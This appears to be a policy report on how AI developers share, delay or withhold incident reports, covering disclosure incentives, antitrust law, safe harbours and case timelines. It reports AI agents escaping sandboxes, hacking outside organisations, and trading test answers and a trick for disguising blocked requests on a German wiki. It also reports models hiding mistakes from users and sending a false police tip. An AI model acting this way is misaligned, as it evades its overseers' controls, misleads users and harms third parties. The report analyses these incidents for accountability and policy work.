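A's messages have different audiences, which it could mark using the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention cybersecurity teams already use. "Red" information is for the named recipients only, "amber" may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, "green" may circulate in the wider security community, and "clear" is public. A might mark its first notice amber so that B's engineers could act on it, its full logs red, and its final lessons clear.

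Graded access of this kind works badly if nobody ever loosens the restrictions. A has no particular reason to go back and release old reports, so each restriction should expire on a set date unless A gives a reason to extend it.

Removing A's name is another way to protect A, and SAFE's drafters intend to do this. *What the evidence list actually defines*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, points out that removing identities is so far only a design principle in the draft. It would also work less well for AI laboratories than for airline pilots, because there are so few laboratories. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum received an anonymous report from one member, each of the others could rule itself out and would have at most five suspects. If the report mentioned a cyberattack test with the safeguards off, and only two of the five ran such tests, a guess between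 those two would be right half the time. Totals can also reveal a name. If a clearinghouse announced two escapes in a quarter and B knew that one was its own, B would need to identify only one other laboratory.

A is harder to identify from a notice about CrateBox, because CrateBox might have thousands of users and the notice needn't mention that anyone's agents escaped. Reports of strange behaviour by a frontier model are easier to trace, because few developers could have sent them. For those reports, rules against using the information to embarrass or sue the sender would probably protect A better than anonymity.

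### When the report is itself dangerous

People who read a report on a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, or to break out of a sound sandbox, can learn the method from it, and so might an agent with web access. The usual remedy is to share the fix without the method, but readers can often infer the method from the fix. For example, anyone who reads "change the proxy from open to allowlist" can work out what an open proxy allows.

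The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 were an easier case in this respect. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing the methods.

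Defenders could still act because the fix already existed. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. A bank can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

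Anthropic doesn't keep all such findings secret. In July, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them let other researchers check the results without helping criminals break anything.

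Withholding the details did some harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages from government and industry, in which even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was and cryptocurrencies plunged. A single first notice listing which systems were safe, who should act and by when might have prevented some of this. Even a vague warning also reveals that there is a weakness to find, and two companies had already found weaknesses independently.

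The arrangement gave the US government a good deal of influence over what the rest of the world learned. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement suggests they are continuing the research. It mentions no report to any other government, although people everywhere use the same encryption.

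Other AI developers need different information than banks do, because their own models may soon be able to find the same weaknesses. They should test for that ability and stop customers from using it. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding such safeguards. They could tell a rival which kinds of request to block and how capable a model must be before the safeguards are needed, without revealing the attack, though a list of blocked requests would hint at where to look. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but have withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long they took to inform the government.

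## Why might a developer keep an incident from its rivals?

A's engineer could write her first notice in a few minutes, but A's lawyers and executives would probably decide whether she could send it. A would bear most of the downsides of sending it, while B and C would get most of the benefit.

### The costs and gains of telling

Customers who hear that developer A's agents escaped their sandbox may move to its rival B, even if B uses the same faulty sandbox and has avoided an incident only by luck. Marking the incident notice confidential reduces this risk, but B's sales staff would still have a strong incentive to tell customers.

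The notice could also be used against A in court. The owners of the computers that A's agents contacted might sue, and A's admission that it had skipped its containment tests would help them prove negligence. Public authorities can sue too, as California did over the Hugging Face break-in. Even a regulator with no power to punish the escape might ask about A's other tests.

Incident reports can give rivals commercially useful information. A report on how often an agent misbehaves shows B what A is testing and roughly how capable its agents are. News of A's response may be even more useful. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) and its work on its next model after the Hugging Face break-in. A rival that heard privately about such a pause would know it had time to catch up.

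Developer A may receive warnings from developers B and C in return for sharing its own. This gives A a reason to share only if it would lose those warnings by staying silent. If the group sends every warning to every member, A does best by receiving the others' warnings and sharing none of its own.

A also benefits if B avoids an accident, because one company's accident can bring pressure on all developers. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for the whole industry to slow down, he pointed to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But A gets only part of the benefit of preventing an accident. Suppose its warning lowers the chance of a serious accident at B by five percentage points, and such an accident would cost each of six large developers 20 units in lost business and stricter regulation. A's expected gain is 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, and the six together gain 6. If sending the warning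 costs A 4 units, A is worse off for sending it, although the industry as a whole gains.

Openness can also help a company's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices attract staff and push other companies to adopt the same practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in this account. His argument also applies mainly to public disclosures, since job applicants won't hear about a confidential warning to B.

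### A simple decision rule

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an offender that can either report itself and be sure to pay a fine, or stay silent and risk a larger one. The offender reports itself if the fine for reporting is lower than the fine for getting caught multiplied by the probability of getting caught.

A's decision is similar, except that its costs go beyond fines and sharing brings some benefit. In the formula below, the letters B and C stand for amounts, not laboratories:

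- C is the cost of disclosing the incident.
- B is the benefit of disclosing it.
- F is the extra penalty if others discover that A concealed it.
- p is the probability that the incident comes out anyway.

Disclosure costs A a net C − B. Silence costs nothing unless the incident comes out, and then it costs C + F. So disclosure pays when:

C − B < p × (C + F)

Suppose C = 10, B = 1 and F = 20. A then loses 9 if it discloses the escape, and 30 if it conceals the escape and is found out. The two choices are equally bad for A when the chance of being found out is 9/30, or 30%. If A thinks that chance is only 10%, its expected loss from concealment is 3, so it keeps quiet. At 50%, the expected loss rises to 15 and A discloses.

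The numbers are invented, but varying them shows which changes would matter most.

| Change from the basic case | Calculation | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/30 | 0.30 |
| No extra penalty for concealment (F = 0) | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| A much larger penalty (F = 80) | 9/90 | 0.10 |
| More benefit from sharing (B = 4) | 6/30 | 0.20 |
| Disclosure costs 5 instead of 10, but only for those who disclose | 4/30 | 0.13 |

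The second row most closely matches peer sharing today. No known law or agreement penalises A for failing to warn laboratory B, so F is only the embarrassment a cover-up adds. If that is small, speaking is in A's own interest only when the story is nearly certain to come out. A regulator can raise F by fining concealment, and better checking would raise p.

### What the rule leaves out

Applying the rule to one incident at a time can wrongly favor silence. Suppose A has concealed five incidents, each with a 10% chance of coming out. If discovering one doesn't expose the others, silence has a total expected cost of 15, compared with 45 for disclosure. But if one discovery prompts an investigation that exposes all five, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the expected cost of silence rises to about 61, which is more than the cost of disclosure.

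The rule also assumes that A and its rivals deal with one another only once. In practice, they will do so for years, and a laboratory that learned A had let it run a faulty sandbox might stop sending A warnings. If A valued those future warnings at 15, its loss from discovered concealment would rise from 30 to 45, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.2. But repeated dealings can also encourage concealment, if the laboratories come to expect silence from one another and none wants to be the first to share.

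The calculation also leaves out conscience. An engineer at A may want to warn B simply because someone could get hurt, and A's chief executive may agree even if the warning loses A money. If A's lawyers refuse to send the notice, the engineer might leak it, so A's estimate of p should depend partly on how its staff feel about keeping the secret.

Finally, some costs arise only from telling. Handing a rival useful information is one, and the risk of breaking antitrust law is another.

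### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that no justification can make them legal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists incident sharing among the useful forms of cooperation between laboratories and says the legal risk of each depends on the details.

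American officials dealt with a similar question in 2014, when some companies were afraid to warn competitors about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such information with the kinds that do worry enforcers, including prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. Applied to A, the distinction looks roughly like this:

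| What A might tell B | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Which sandbox setting to change | Low |
| How often an agent misbehaved, and on what task | Low |
| That A has stopped training its next model until March | Higher, because it reveals A's plans |
| That A will delay its next model if B delays too | Very high |

The last message proposes an agreement to restrict output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se. A safety motive may not protect the companies. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) describes a Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company could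 spend years in court finding out and would risk triple damages.

One kind of scheme combines incident sharing with a slowdown. Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work and notifies the other developers, which then pause work on similar models. The notice reports a danger, but it also triggers a joint restriction on output. A developer can avoid that restriction by telling a rival what went wrong and letting the rival decide for itself what to do.

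A developer may keep an incident from its rivals because it fears that sharing it would break antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers simply contact their counterparts at a rival. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still seeking views on a replacement in 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the review often takes months. In April 2026, the acting head of the department's antitrust division added to the worry by saying that companies should not be "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

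Just Security's best evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify "distillation", in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. This is good evidence about distillation, where a joint response might mean refusing certain customers or delaying a release. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because the Forum's members already have an agreement for sharing vulnerabilities that their lawyers spent a year making legally safe. Antitrust law may explain why A's engineer cannot call B on her own authority, but it doesn't explain why A's management would refuse to send a notice about a sandbox setting. The article also recommends an exemption that its own writers helped to develop.

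### Who wants an exemption?

Amodei asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He wanted it mainly so that laboratories could discuss slowing AI development. A developer doesn't need that permission to tell a rival about an incident involving a sandbox.

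OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed. He said on 15 September that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as an industry whose companies help one another with safety. He is probably right that developers don't need a waiver to share incident reports.

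Three days later, four consumers brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs cite the companies' public statements, using Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. The suit concerns a slowdown, not incident sharing, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that even asking for permission is dangerous.

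Officials have been unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, also said in an interview that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. These assurances are useful to A, but they don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

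Some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request "a ruse". The objection is persuasive against a joint slowdown, since the leading companies could agree on a pace that protected their lead. It is weaker against incident sharing, which gives a small laboratory information it could not easily get on its own. But if A warned only the other large developers, its smaller competitors would be the last to fix their sandboxes. An exemption could address this by protecting only developers that make safety warnings available to every exposed developer.

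### The Banks–Schiff bill

The main proposal in Congress is Senators Schiff and Banks's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to a delay, but not before sharing information.

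The bill would probably cover A's escape, even if it happened during testing and hurt nobody, because the bill's list of risks includes AI that could substantially reduce a developer's ability to monitor, control or contain it. But A would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action served any other purpose. B could use the warning only for security and would need internal controls to keep it from other staff, such as those in sales. The bill would not protect price fixing, market sharing, boycotts or exchanges of cost information.

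None of this would oblige A to say anything, or protect it from a regulator or a lawsuit by the owners of the outside computers. It would remove one deterrent to sharing, and probably not the largest. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI still makes a shrewd case for it in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), saying that once companies can share without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

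The bill would protect both incident sharing and agreed delays, which has made it more controversial than a bill on sharing alone would be. Critics mainly object to protecting agreed delays, which are much closer than incident sharing to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Few object to a laboratory reporting a faulty sandbox.

Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta had already offered a similar text in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have required notice of a delay to the FTC as well. A Bloomberg report of 15 September, carried by Claims Journal, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the Senate proposal had gone into the defence bill, but it also said there was only a slim chance of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year. Two days later, *Senators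 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Congress was still debating the bill in early December, so the exemption gave A no protection when its engineer found the escape.

### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Supporters of the bill model it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed because the agencies' 2014 statement had not reassured companies enough. The Act lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another with them, for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law. Nobody can sue a company for sharing such information if it follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal details. Information that a company shares with the federal government keeps its trade secret protection and is exempt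 from freedom of information requests. Governments may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

These protections cover only the act of sharing. If A's agents damaged somebody's computer, the owner could still sue A. The Act also does not require anyone to share, and its protections were not enough to bring wide participation in the government's main sharing programme.

Whether the Act covers AI incidents is disputed. Just Security says it does not reach the current set of AI risks, while Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it covers relevant research shared between laboratories. Coverage probably varies by incident. The Act protects information about a "security vulnerability", which includes a flaw in software or procedure that could help defeat a security control. The hole in A's sandbox fits that definition well, even though no human attacker was involved. An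 agent's plan to copy private email might also fit, because it threatens the confidentiality of data. But Anthropic's model defeated no security control when it sent a false tip to the police, so a warning about that behaviour would be hard to bring under the Act. The same is true of a report that a model lies to its users or gives dangerous medical advice.

The Act has also become less dependable. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that began the next day. Congress revived it in November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A developer deciding whether to send a warning in December 2026 would first have to check that Congress had renewed the Act again, which makes its protection less useful than a permanent one.

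### Would a safe harbour protect negligence?

A safe harbour can protect the warning, the developer's admissions or its original conduct. Which of these it protects greatly affects the risk that careless companies will escape the consequences of their mistakes, a worry critics have about any such rule.

Protecting the warning from antitrust claims excuses almost no negligence, because the people A harmed can still sue. Representative Moran's bill would bar the use of A's report as evidence. This stronger protection would make A's lawyers more comfortable with a frank account of the skipped tests, but it would also take the clearest proof away from the victims. They could still ask a court to make A hand over its logs, but only if they knew that A was responsible. Immunity for the accident itself would appeal most to A but be worst for everyone else, because A would have less reason to test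 its sandbox.

Supporters exaggerate when they say that no company will share information without protection. The Frontier Model Forum's members share some information without a special exemption, and OpenAI has publicly admitted to a serious break-in. But the incidents that companies choose to share may be those that do little damage to disclose, or that would have come out anyway.

Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests a compromise in which a safe harbour removes only part of the loss from disclosure. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that its escape will become known, so it expects to lose 3 by staying silent. Since A gains 1 from sharing, it will disclose only if the loss from disclosure is less than 4. The safe harbour would therefore have to remove a little over 6 of the original 10. A's net loss would then be just under 3, almost the same as its expected loss from staying silent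 without the safe harbour, so its incentive to be careful would barely weaken.

The case for a discount is weaker when discovery is likely. If a victim has already found A's traces in its logs, A expects to pay heavily anyway, and a discount would reduce its accountability while producing little new information. So a safe harbour should protect only developers that report before someone else finds the incident, and should lapse if the report is false or leaves out something important. It should also require A to tell the victims, who could otherwise lose their claims without learning that they had any. Regulators would have to set the discount without knowing p, since nobody can count the incidents that never come out.

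## Have AI developers disclosed the incidents they knew about?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents voluntarily, but often months after they happened. OpenAI knew about at least one incident for weeks before outsiders exposed it. Its record is the best documented, largely because California has investigated the company and outside researchers have searched for traces of its agents. Developers have withheld a good deal of information about incidents, but few of these omissions clearly broke a law.

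### California's complaint

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and what he calls a wider pattern. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI had by then publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations.

The two figures show that OpenAI kept at least 54 incidents from the public only if they count the same kind of event and all 27 public incidents are among the 80 or so. The gap could be smaller, because one public report might cover several losses of control. If each covered three on average, the two figures would match. The gap could also be larger, because OpenAI has published cases in which a model hid mistakes from a user, which may not count as losing control of an agent. If some of the 27 are of this kind, more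 of the 80 or so remain unpublished.

The state describes the larger figure in two ways. The complaint says OpenAI admitted that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face break-in "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The second description sounds much worse, because an agent can escape control without attacking anyone. The complaint alleges, for example, that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases and that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks.

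A dated list of the incidents would answer most of this question, but California doesn't seem to have one. Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages.

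OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also says the suit singles out OpenAI over something every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI will keep sharing information with Bonta's office. In his quoted remarks, he neither disputes the two figures nor explains the difference between them.

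In its lawsuit, California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety. It does not claim that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline, which is consistent with state officials' earlier conclusion that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in. So even if the figure of 80 incidents is accurate and OpenAI kept most of them from the public, it may not have broken California's reporting law.

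### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents started posting on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, on 24 May 2026. They left roughly 17,000 posts, in which they swapped test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting it, so the agents made backup pages. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

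OpenAI said nothing publicly about the incident until 5 September, a day after Reuters broke the story. According to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety non-profit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had found the posts in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents.

It is hard to say exactly when OpenAI knew. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) says that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". If the visitor on 21 June understood what the posts were, somebody at OpenAI knew for 76 days before the company acknowledged it, though one employee's visit does not show that management knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar gap inside the company. In late May, one team had seen agents using an internal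 message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance.

OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki episode by saying that it had historically treated misalignment as a subject for research publications. It treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident because the agents had compromised the security of both companies. This distinction has some merit. In the wiki episode, the agents filled a nearly abandoned public website with notes, which is much less serious than stealing credentials from a company's servers.

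But it is a poor guide to what other developers need to know. The posts included methods for escaping a sandbox, including a trick that made blocked requests look like traffic to a legitimate address on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A laboratory that ran its agents on Azure would have wanted to check for this in June. Stan argues that OpenAI has been publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. The laboratory could not have learned which requests to look for from a general statement that models sometimes evade oversight.

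The research explanation also doesn't account for everything OpenAI did. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, adds that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denies that its lawyers pressured anyone. The refusal shows that OpenAI passed up a direct opportunity to disclose the wiki, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to hide it, because a company facing investigations may decline to answer questions on legal advice.

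According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to report the episode. The EU position is less clear because the deadlines in the Code of Practice do not cover this kind of event, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission is not public. If OpenAI filed it before 4 September, it had told a regulator but not the public. A later filing would look more like a response to exposure.

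### Slow to notice, or slow to tell

Other incidents came out late for different reasons. A developer may hide an incident, take too long to report it, fail to notice it, or believe in good faith that it falls outside the developer's definition of an incident. The last column of this table gives the explanation that best fits the public evidence.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others | Who found it | Likeliest explanation |
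|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | May and June 2026 | Weeks before 4 September, perhaps by 21 June | Public, 5 September; EU, date secret | Wiki moderator, then outside researchers | Narrow definition, possibly concealment |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 2026 | 19 to 20 July | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July | Victim, then OpenAI | Late detection |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | Australian government, 10 September | OpenAI | Late detection, then delay |
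| Anthropic, three test escapes | Before its review that summer | During the review | Public, by September | Anthropic | Late detection |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July 2026 | Late September | Police, early October | Anthropic | Late detection |
| Meta, outside organisation hacked | Months before disclosure | By August | Public, August | Apparently Meta | Unclear |

OpenAI responded quickly to the Hugging Face break-in once it noticed its agents' activity, and connected the two the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, objects that the company made the connection only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The dates support this, although OpenAI's own security alert started its investigation. Without Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn whose servers its agents had entered.

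OpenAI was slow to identify the Medicare breach and slow to report it. The breach occurred in June and OpenAI identified it in August, between 32 and 91 days later depending on the exact dates. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 15 days of discovery, it would have missed the deadline unless it identified the breach on or after 26 August. Australia had no such rule for AI agents. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

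The portal was one of many places where OpenAI's agents had overstepped their limits. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). It found these cases while reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months (Nairametrics, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents*, 2026). The notices count in OpenAI's favour, since many of the recipients might never have noticed the agents. Unlike the two earlier counts, this one is of organisations, and one escape can affect several of them.

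Anthropic discovered its three escapes when it reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face break-in. Meta's model hacked an outside organisation during a security evaluation after a misconfiguration gave it internet access, and Meta said the cause was similar to that of earlier incidents at other firms. Both companies had made roughly the same mistake as laboratory A. A warning from Anthropic might have helped Meta, but Anthropic could not have sent one before it discovered its own escapes. Meta may have had something to report earlier. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, but the delay doesn't show how long each company had known about them.

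The 20 September episode in California's complaint suggests that detection has improved at OpenAI. The company allegedly noticed the escape within minutes, compared with about ten days for the Hugging Face break-in. But the training run did not stop automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

### OpenAI's published reports

OpenAI began publishing regular misalignment reports on 16 September, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki incident. The first six described models that had, for example, hidden mistakes from users or uploaded files to the public internet in order to cite them. The oldest case dated from October 2025, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

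OpenAI had known about some of these cases for weeks or months before it published them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists one that OpenAI discovered on 9 August, one on 9 July and several on 25 May. OpenAI published them 38, 69 and 114 days after discovery, respectively. No rule set a deadline, and at least some of these cases were minor. In one, the model had the right answer to a question about lakes but uploaded a file so that it would have a web page to cite.

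The new framework should shorten such delays. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review, have no fixed timetable. This is understandable because they take longer to investigate, but they are also the cases most likely to matter to outsiders.

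Fortune counted 19 published cases in the series by 16 October, and California counted 27 public incidents a month later. OpenAI says it may publish a report before it has fully fixed the behaviour, and that the reports may help other developers whose systems reach similar capabilities. The series is the closest thing in the public record to a regular warning from one laboratory to its rivals.

But OpenAI still chooses which incidents to report. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's own safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI described the first six reports as an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers. It has also acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository. A reader of the series in November therefore could not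 have known that OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control.

### The cases nobody has disclosed

The public record cannot show what share of known incidents developers have disclosed, because it leaves out the undisclosed ones. It also leaves out any private warnings between developers. California's figures come closest to showing that share, but they cover only one company, may not count the same events, and depend on that company's own classification.

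The incidents that outsiders found are also unusual. Von Arx and her colleagues could trace the wiki posts because the agents wrote on a public site, used names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and sent 98.5% of their edits from Azure addresses. If the agents had used ordinary names on a private server, the researchers would not have found the posts. Outsiders are therefore more likely to catch incidents that leave public, identifiable traces than incidents that don't, which may be just as serious.

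The record also doesn't allow a fair ranking of companies. OpenAI has published a larger number of embarrassing cases than its rivals, but it has also searched a huge amount of data under pressure from investigators. A developer that kept few logs and never reviewed them would have nothing to disclose and might look safer.

### Scores for earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to share information about risks with other companies and governments. Sixteen companies had signed by mid-2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

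The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. A company with excellent security would therefore score badly if it kept its practices secret.

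The reverse problem matters more for incidents. A company can score well by publishing policies and joining the right organisations, and still keep quiet about an escape. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025, but a year later it acknowledged the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. The study was not designed to predict such conduct, but its result is a reason not to treat a high transparency score as evidence that a company reports all its incidents.

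The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, assesses incident reporting more directly in its *AI Safety Index*. One indicator covers companies' commitments and track records on reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. A panel of outside experts considers it alongside other evidence when giving each company a letter grade for information sharing, which counts towards an overall grade. The indicator is not scored separately. No company received an overall grade above C+ in July 2025 or in the next edition, that December.

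Both editions came out before the incidents of summer 2026. The panel worked from public material and companies' survey answers, so it would have had no reason to lower a developer's grade for an escape the developer had kept entirely secret.

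## How much goes unreported in industries where reporting is mandatory?

Researchers who compared mandatory reports with independent records in American hospitals and workplaces usually found that more than half of the reportable events were missing from the mandatory reports. They could make the comparison because an injured person leaves other records, such as a medical chart or an insurance claim. AI incidents often leave no such record outside the developer, so nobody can yet measure the same gap for AI. Several of the reasons people in other industries gave for not reporting probably apply to AI laboratories too.

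### Hospitals

In American hospitals, the same event may have to be reported twice. Staff are supposed to report it to the hospital's safety managers, usually through an incident reporting system. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, requires hospitals to track harm to patients, and most use such systems to do it. About half the states also require hospitals to report certain events to a state office, which a hospital can hardly do if its staff never reported the event internally.

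*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, tested hospitals' internal incident reporting systems. It used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders flagged suspicious cases, and physicians reviewed those patients' records and found 302 events in which medical care had caused harm. The office then asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured these events. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them (14%), including only two of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability.

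Some hospitals may have lost reports in the two years before the inspector general asked for them, or withheld them. But the true rate could be as high as half only if hospitals lost or withheld more than 100 reports.

Hospital administrators attributed most of the gap to staff not recognising events as reportable, which they thought had happened with 62% of all the events. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect of the treatment. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common cause of harm, apparently because a harm can become so familiar that staff stop seeing it as an incident. Another 25% of events went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. The administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

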